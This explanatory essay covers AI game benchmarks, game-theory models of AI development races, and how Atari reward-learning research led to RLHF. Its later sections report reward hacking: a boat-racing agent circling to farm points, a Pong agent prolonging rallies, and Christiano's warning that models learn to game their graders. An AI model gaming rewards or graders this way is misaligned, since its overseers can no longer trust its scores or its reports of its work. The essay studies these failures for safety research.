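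A simpler explanation for much of the rise in 2026 is that the models already had most of the necessary ability and needed a better memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write a game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. Using unmodified models that were on sale by July, they scored 99% on the public games with Claude and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are inflated because the team reran games that had gone badly, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score. Still, a model that couldn't work out unfamiliar rules would score far below 95%.

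The foundation's own trials are a reason for caution about such harnesses. A specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another game. Astra's 99.9% is therefore more impressive than the July results, because it came on games OpenAI could not study beforehand and with features OpenAI had built for general use.

The scores of smaller models also suggest that companies haven't been training all their models for this test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in late September, while its cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% nine days later. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a Kaggle entry that compressed an open model to run on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. The harness and the games were different, so the Kaggle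 and Haiku scores aren't directly comparable, but a determined developer could get a high score from a modest model. Anthropic apparently didn't think a high score for Haiku was worth that effort, though it may have made more effort with its flagship models, whose scores attract the headlines.

This looks mostly like general models improving for commercial reasons, while companies take care over how the improvement is measured. An agent that fixes software also has to explore something unfamiliar, remember what it has tried and plan its next steps, so OpenAI would have wanted these abilities even without ARC-AGI-3. Given the o3 case, some deliberate training for the benchmark also shouldn't be ruled out.

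### The people who did respond

ARC-AGI-3 had a much clearer effect on people outside the leading companies. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) counts 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest. Faisal reports that the two Kaggle contests of 2026, one on ARC-AGI-2 and one on ARC-AGI-3, drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. The second contest must account for some of the growth, and coding agents have made entering easier, but prizes of nearly $1 million very likely contributed too.

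ARC Prize added a $37,500 award for the best open-source entries at the end of June to encourage people to try new ideas halfway through the contest (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs came first with a small open model that plays each game by writing and running Python code. The same team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with a score of 72.56%, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

Frieder's entry shows how much work some teams did for this one benchmark. Its agents test a guess about the rules with a short series of moves, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can consult later. Frieder also used reinforcement learning on records of earlier play to train the version of the model that takes over after six hours. Frieder found that no single component accounted for the score.

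The foundation expects the most general ideas from harnesses built by outsiders to end up in commercial models. It believes this happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Games would then influence leading developers indirectly, through free research by people competing for prizes. Retained reasoning and compaction are poor examples of this, though, because OpenAI was already using both in its products.

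### Chess, Pokémon and League of Legends

There is even less evidence of spending on the other recent game events. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened Game Arena, a site where language models play against each other, with the chess event that o3 won. Google later added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing. During the chess event, Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI had spent almost no effort on chess, although its Grok 4 later reached the final. That claim would make xAI look better whether Grok 4 won or lost, but it is quite believable given how badly the finalists played by the standards of ordinary chess programs.

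Pokémon became an informal test in February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and publicised the three badges it had won in the game. A few months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in a run by an independent engineer, and Google's executives celebrated it. By 2026 the models needed less help. Sol finished *FireRed* on an outsider's stream with a harness that showed it only the screen, whereas the 2025 harnesses had read information from the game's memory.

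Guides to Pokémon are widely available online, so these runs show more about persistence and memory than about learning something new. OpenAI also mentioned a run at *Slay the Spire 2* that Ethan Mollick, an academic, had shared. That card game came out after Sol's training data ended, which avoids part of this problem. Outsiders did much of the work in these examples, and the companies got publicity without having to build another system like OpenAI Five.

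In November 2025 Musk proposed that Grok 5, xAI's next major model, play the best human team at *League of Legends* in 2026. The game is a real-time contest between teams of five, much like Dota 2. Under his conditions, Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and it would react and click no faster than a person. These conditions address two of the complaints about OpenAI Five, that it read the game's data directly and that it was too fast. Meeting the challenge would require a substantial project. T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, replied that it was ready.

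It isn't clear that the match took place. ARC Prize's list of tested models runs to 20 November 2026 and includes Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 5, so the intended player may not have been available by then. xAI could have used an unreleased version, but Musk would have had good reason to publicise a win. A challenge that takes only a social media post is weak evidence of competition unless a company then assigns people and compute to it.

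### Games beside coding, mathematics and paid work

OpenAI featured a game benchmark unusually prominently when it launched GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the announcement highlighted the 99.9% score and included no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from paid jobs. The omission is odd for a company that defines AGI by economically valuable work. Perhaps the GDPval result was less impressive, or perhaps OpenAI thought a near-perfect score would be easier to explain.

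Google made a different choice four weeks later. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the model as one for coding, office work and cyber defence, which are jobs that customers would pay for. Kavukcuoglu had been one of the researchers behind DeepMind's Atari program in 2013, so a lack of interest in games can't explain the choice. Argon had a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score of its own within two weeks, at least with the Provider Adapter.

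Independent testers use games even less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the ten tests behind the firm's Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models. They include GDPval, programming tasks and difficult science questions, but no games. Developers took the older ARC puzzles more seriously. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that four leading laboratories published ARC-AGI scores in the official descriptions of their models that year.

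Mathematical proofs now demonstrate AI progress to the public much as Go did in 2016. A proof of a famous conjecture impresses people who can't follow it, and it is either correct or not. Critics also can't dismiss it by objecting to the harness, as they can with a game score. To argue that Sol was too capable to deserve its 7.8% score, OpenAI mentioned the cycle double cover conjecture before Pokémon. In December, ARC Prize's organisers cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude as a sign of the year's progress.

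### Which records would settle the matter

Training records would be more useful than announcements. Developers now train models on large collections of practice tasks, and a dated list of those tasks would show whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic added grid games without instructions after March 2026. If they did, ARC-AGI-3 influenced their development. If the models practised mainly on code and office software, or the collections already included such games in 2025, the high scores were a by-product of training for other purposes. Contracts with outside suppliers of practice tasks would add dates and prices.

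Developers could also publish ARC-AGI-3 scores from different points in a model's training. A sudden jump without similar gains on other tests of exploration and planning would suggest that the developer had trained the model specifically for the benchmark. The best comparison would be between two versions of one model, one trained with ARC-like material and one without, but ARC Prize lacked this comparison for o3.

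An outsider such as ARC Prize could run a cruder test by changing how the games look, for example by building new games on a hexagonal grid or describing the colours with random symbols instead of the usual numbers. If models had practised on lookalikes, their scores should then fall more than people's. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, won't be a clean test of this because it aims to measure invention, and low scores might only mean that it is harder.

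Even proof that a company had trained a model specifically for a game benchmark would not settle whether the benchmark drives competition. A company can add a thousand puzzle games to a model's training without raising its budget or moving its release date, which would only slightly redirect its work. OpenAI's internal messages from the five days after 24 July, when Claude Opus 5 took the record, could help answer the question. If people asked in them for more compute, more staff or an earlier launch of GPT-6, that would be evidence that a game had made a leading developer compete harder.

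## Whether racing makes developers less careful

Game milestones may explain little of today's competition between AI developers, but that competition could affect safety whatever started it. A developer might skip tests or safeguards to finish before a rival. A race could also make AI more dangerous even if nobody skips anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts from the fact that researchers can use AI systems to help with safety research. If competition doubles the pace of development, companies replace each generation of systems twice as fast, and researchers have half as long to use it. Developers then reach any given level of capability knowing less about how to handle it.

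That argument is only about speed. Whether racing also makes developers less careful depends on what they choose to do under pressure. Much of the formal work on this question builds on one short model from 2013.

### A race that rewards skipping precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

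c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions matter.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

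The maximum capability, µ, determines how much a team can gain from recklessness. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution adds one point on a scale of ten, which will rarely change the winner. If µ is 0.5, that one point outweighs any difference in capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, explains that when µ is high, firms give up a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety.

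Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

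s = µ ÷ 2e,

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that point neither team can do better by changing its own level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

### Two teams with numbers

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. One has a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.2.

| What each team knows | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Chance of disaster |
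|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Its own capability | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |

When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A weak team knows that it is probably behind, so it takes more risks.

When both capabilities are public, the follower will drop all its precautions if that gives it any chance of winning, because it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. This brings its score to 1.2. The leader can then take at most 0.4 of precautions, which lowers its own score from 1.6 to 1.2. If it took any more, the follower could overtake it.

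Public knowledge of both teams' capabilities sometimes reduces the risk. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.3, the leader could take every precaution and still win, so the risk would be zero. If the leader knew only its own capability, it would worry about a close rival and accept a 5% risk. With these settings, public knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability in half of all possible pairings. It is still more dangerous on average, because the winner takes large risks whenever the lead is narrow, while a lead of 1 already brings the risk to zero and a lead of 1.6 can't lower it further.

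Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the average risk over all pairings.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The result in the first row, that the danger rises as teams know more, surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They likened teams that don't know their own capability to AI organisations at the time, which knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A public milestone gives developers some of this missing knowledge. AlphaGo's win showed that a method worked and who was good at it, and in this model both kinds of information could have raised the risk.

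The last row is an exception. When recklessness matters a lot and the teams are only moderately hostile, knowing each other's capabilities is safer than knowing only their own.

The third row suggests that attracting new teams could matter more than revealing capabilities. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% even when all capabilities are already public. However, adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

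An enmity of 1 seems too high for companies. A company that comes second can still sell its product, and its staff would presumably prefer that to a catastrophe. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who doubted that people would end up "literally racing ahead with no thought to safety". It also reports doubts that there is any single point at which a developer could say it had won. OpenAI's work on Dota 2, which continued after DeepMind won at Go, supports this second doubt. If there is no such point, a developer can't win everything by sacrificing a little safety, so it is less tempted to try.

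### When the best team can lose

Another strong assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 1, a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning, so luck often decides the winner. When m is 6, the same lead gives a 95% chance. As m grows without limit, the best state always wins, as in the 2013 model.

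Public information then leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut their precautions if they learn they are close. The danger from close races shrinks quickly as luck plays a bigger part, because giving up some safety no longer raises the chance of winning much. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than states knowing only their own capabilities when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that.

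The effect of a milestone depends partly on how decisive developers think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when people understand how resources turn into progress, and they give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent far more on development and later went ahead with the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

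In 2018, Andrej Karpathy claimed that AI progress came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, which amounts to believing that the race is fairly decisive. Game projects such as OpenAI's Dota 2 bot may have strengthened this belief by showing that more compute produced better play. If so, milestones could have raised the risk both by making the race seem more decisive and by revealing who was ahead.

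The same study gives Sputnik as an example of public information starting a close race. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957. It then hurried; a launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. In the missile race of the 1950s, by contrast, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength without proof. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved that it had a large lead.

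These examples show governments speeding up but include little direct evidence about precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, so the examples aren't a test of it.

AI companies all run powerful systems of their own, so it matters whether the model lets a loser's system cause a disaster too. If it does, each side has less reason to be careful, because its precautions put only itself at a disadvantage but make both sides safer. When enmity is 1, neither side has any knowledge of capabilities, and both are equally responsible for overall safety, each side takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered. The exception is a race mild enough that the sides would have chosen complete safety if only the winner's precautions mattered.

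The other change is to let states decide when to use a risky technology, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe do in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap between leader and follower raises the risk when the states are very hostile but lowers it when they are less hostile. A milestone that lets a follower catch up with the leader could therefore reduce the risk between very hostile states, the opposite of what happens in the 2013 model.

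### Restraint that rivals can check

In the models so far, a developer can't promise to be careful on condition that its rival is careful too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can make this promise. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its AI, from not at all to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what researchers know how to make safe. Once it goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does.

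Whether the firms race or keep a safe pace depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters would strike if they raced. In one example, safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the hazard is above 1, it no longer makes sense for both firms always to race. Between those values, either racing or a safe pace can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

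At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms that both keep to the safe pace each get a payoff of 0.400, while two that race each get 0.345. Both would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone. If a firm that is slightly ahead slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff falls from 0.3448 to 0.3396.

Firms can keep each other to the safe pace by threatening to speed up if another does. But the threat works only if they find out in time that a rival has sped up, and AI companies often have more capable models internally than they have released. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same example, assuming that the hazard stays at 0.9 however far the firms go beyond the safe limit. The units of time are arbitrary.

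| Delay before a rival can see new progress | Payoff from secretly racing | Payoff from keeping to the safe pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

If a rival reacts without delay, cheating lowers a firm's payoff by about 14%. If the delay is more than about 0.61, cheating raises the firm's payoff, because the firm has built a lasting lead by the time its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follow their research.

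Fudenberg and Koh's model and Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model are about different kinds of information, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once. They can't respond to what a rival does later, so they can use the information only to decide how many precautions to drop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals have been doing and can punish them for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the single choice but add luck, and get a different result from Armstrong and colleagues.

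A game milestone mostly shows how capable a developer's program is. Other companies learned from AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui how well DeepMind's program had played three months earlier, but not how fast DeepMind was working by the time they heard or what precautions it was taking. The warning from the 2013 model therefore applies to milestones more directly than the case for transparency does. To get the benefits Fudenberg and Koh describe, a developer would have to let others watch its work continuously, not just in a televised match.

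Fear of a disaster may also fail to restrain developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hurt them whoever caused it and so cancels out when they compare going first with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do respond to the danger, because a leader that slows down makes a disaster less likely. In practice, a developer's caution may depend on whether it believes that its own restraint would reduce the risk or merely let someone else cause the same disaster.

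*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

### Eighteen months or 69

Gan estimates how much racing might matter, using a model in which three laboratories divide their compute between customers, safety and research into more capable AI. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule on how much compute goes to research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%.

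Gan took the 75% and the 18 months as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to put half their compute into research. The model therefore isn't evidence that racing is this dangerous, but it can be used to estimate how much a slower pace might help if it were. In the model, delay helps a great deal because safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the usual rate there cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

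Gan also calculates how much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule comes from competition. Even without a contest, a lab might go too fast because it bears only part of the harm its speed could cause. Removing the contest alone closes more than 90% of the gap, or 69% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Both figures depend on the order in which the two causes are removed, and averaging over both orders lowers them to 65% and 44%.

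In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the assumed share, would lower the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. The speed of the race therefore adds more to the risk in the model than neglect of safety research does, which supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about time. Restraint by one lab also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

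### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, each player earned points and chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

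| Player's choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and if the players were tied, they split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

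Under these rules, a player does best by being slightly less careful than the rival, who has the same incentive. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe gets 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win the whole prize, at a 10% risk of losing it, and gives an expected 99 points. Choosing Unsafe every round gives an expected 12.

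From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

Players were influenced most by their rival's choices. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high, controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors.

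The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han report the effect of falling behind in a chart and regressions, but give no overall percentage for players who were behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is only just statistically significant, and is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was the opposite, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations also points slightly in that direction. It seems safer to conclude that people copied an unsafe rival than that falling behind made them reckless.

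Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas models of AI races mostly concern disasters that hurt everyone. The £2 at stake is also a poor substitute for a company's future.

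The players could always see each other's moves and progress, so the experiment also doesn't test whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous. Hiding the rival's position from half the pairs would come much closer to testing the 2013 model.

### What developers have said and done

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated competition between developers or states as one of the two most severe of 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations took no new measures. With practical safeguards, their estimate fell below 10%. These are opinions about what competition might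 do, and they don't show that any particular developer cut a test short.

Some evidence comes from several safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, including members of the OpenAI team responsible for controlling very capable AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that they said commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They were in a position to know, but a company might set such deadlines to please its investors or customers even if it had no close competitor.

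In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles models with dangerous capabilities, to allow it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, that it would announce the decision, and that it would remain more protective than the other developer. The rule is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards. If other developers adopted the same rule, however, one company's cut could still justify a smaller cut by the next, which is close to how Armstrong and colleagues imagined teams reaching a dangerous equilibrium.

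The US government has applied similar reasoning to regulation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning a race with China. They argue that this invites a race to the bottom on safety, and add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The promise's effect on developers is not well documented. The administration might have wanted fewer rules anyway, and a company with fewer obligations can still test its models carefully.

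Rivals also seem able to encourage each other to be careful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But supporting a slowdown in public is easy, and each of them could sincerely want one while waiting for the others to start.

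Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. A shared standard could make being careful less of a disadvantage, since rivals promise to take the same precautions. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It might improve the companies' precautions while leaving them just as much to gain from beating their rivals.

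## What the game projects did for and against safety

The models and surveys on racing cover AI development in general. Published experiments and OpenAI's emails give some evidence of how the game projects themselves affected the study of safety and developers' sense of urgency.

### Fears at OpenAI in April 2018

On 23 April 2018, Shivon Zilis wrote to Elon Musk that Sam Altman had told her the five-against-five Dota 2 bot was playing better than OpenAI had expected. Its sharp improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought, according to her message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

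This is weak evidence, since Zilis was reporting Altman's account of how his staff felt. She didn't say how many people were worried or whether any wanted to change OpenAI's plans. Still, two months before OpenAI presented the five-player bot to the public, a game project seems to have changed how close some of OpenAI's staff thought AGI was.

Earlier that month OpenAI had published its Charter, a statement of principles. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stages of building AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said it would stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

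The dates give little support for reading the Charter as a response to the Dota bot. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April, three weeks before Zilis's email, and the race clause already had its final wording. The Charter was public by 10 April, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) appeared. Staff may have been worrying for weeks before Zilis heard about it, so Dota could have had some influence. But OpenAI described the Charter as a strategy refined over two years, and its founders had discussed similar dangers long before. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, in case someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware used that science to build an unsafe system.

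Greg Brockman had made a similar promise on 31 January 2018, replying to Musk's warning that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He listed this under the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. In the same email, he asked for custom chips, a massive data centre and hundreds more staff.

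Brockman could sincerely have wanted both. The Charter also argues that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over AGI's effects. A developer who believes this can compete hard for years without breaking its promise, because the promise applies only when a rival is close to building AGI and OpenAI judges it careful enough.

OpenAI repeated the idea in its March 2019 draft announcement of its for-profit arm, saying it would merge with a suitable organisation even if investors got nothing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't repeat the promise to stop competing.

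### The boat that went in circles

Games contributed more clearly to safety research. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an experiment with *CoastRunners*, a boat game in OpenAI's internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a program that scored well would also race well.

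In a boat-racing game, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, so anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that it was superhuman at boat racing.

DeepMind (2020) later used the boat to explain a general problem with reward shaping, the practice of giving a program small rewards on the way to its goal. These rewards can change which strategy is best unless they have a mathematical form called potential-based. Roughly, such a reward would give the boat points for moving forward and take away the same number for moving back, so a full circle would earn nothing. The *CoastRunners* targets instead gave the boat points on every lap.

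One boat in one game can't show how common such failures are, but it was an easily understood example of a problem that would be much more serious in a system with real responsibilities. Clark and Amodei suggested that programs could copy human players, learn from human feedback, or train on many racing games until they learned that the goal is to finish. They warned that the last approach could also fail, because a program trained on many games with little penalty for driving off the road might apply that lesson where doing so could cause real harm.

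### Learning a goal from people's choices

Six months later, Amodei and five colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), which tested human feedback by training programs to play seven Atari games without access to the score. Three of the researchers worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, so the two companies were collaborating on safety in the same month that Sutskever warned Musk about the computing power needed to keep up with Google.

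The training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays the game.
2. A person watches two clips of its play, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by giving each moment of play a number.
4. The program learns by reinforcement learning to play in ways that earn higher numbers, which produces new clips to compare.

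If the numbers for the moments in two clips add up to A and B, the reward model's predicted chance that the person will prefer the first clip is

e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B).

If the first clip's score, A, is 2 and the second's, B, is 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 73%. If the person picks the second, training narrows the gap between the scores. Chess Elo ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

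People compared about 5,500 pairs of clips for each Atari game. The results were usually similar to, or slightly worse than, those from a simulated judge that always chose the clip with more points. In *Enduro*, a driving game, training with human feedback worked better than ordinary training with the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In *Q\*bert*, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

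The method could also teach goals that no score measured. The researchers used about 1,300 comparisons to teach a program to drive level with the other cars in *Enduro* instead of passing them. They used another 900, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

One failure in *Pong*, a simple tennis game, resembled the boat's. In a test where the simulated judge gave all its feedback at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up endless rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as a program's behaviour changes.

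*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), another collaboration between the companies, added recordings of expert players. The combined method did better than copying the experts alone in seven of nine games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, comparisons alone led to no progress, because a person can't choose the better of two clips when neither shows anything useful. The recordings also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. But Ibarz and colleagues found cases of reward hacking, so replacing the game's score with a learned one had not removed the problem.

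Atari suited this research because each game has a score. The researchers could hide the score during training and use it afterwards to check whether the program had learned the right goal. They could not have done this with a task like being helpful, which has no agreed score.

### From Atari to ChatGPT

OpenAI later trained language models in a similar way, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became standard for chatbots. Researchers had developed it partly for safety, but OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose release pushed Google and Microsoft into a race over chatbots.

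Whether this made the research harmful on balance is disputed. Someone who had worked on RLHF defended it in the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic replied that ChatGPT had sparked an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The critic guessed that this was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

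Another commenter argued that OpenAI would have built something equally good anyway. John Schulman, whose team the commenter credited with building ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded. Neither side could test its claim, and the $10 billion figure is only a guess. The commenter seems right that somebody would have tried RLHF or something similar, but even a delay of a year or two could have mattered to safety researchers.

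RLHF has not solved the problem it addressed, either. In his January 2018 email, Brockman had expected OpenAI to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the lead researcher on the 2017 Atari experiments, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is the *CoastRunners* problem in far more capable systems. In an interview that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

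### How to beat a superhuman Go program

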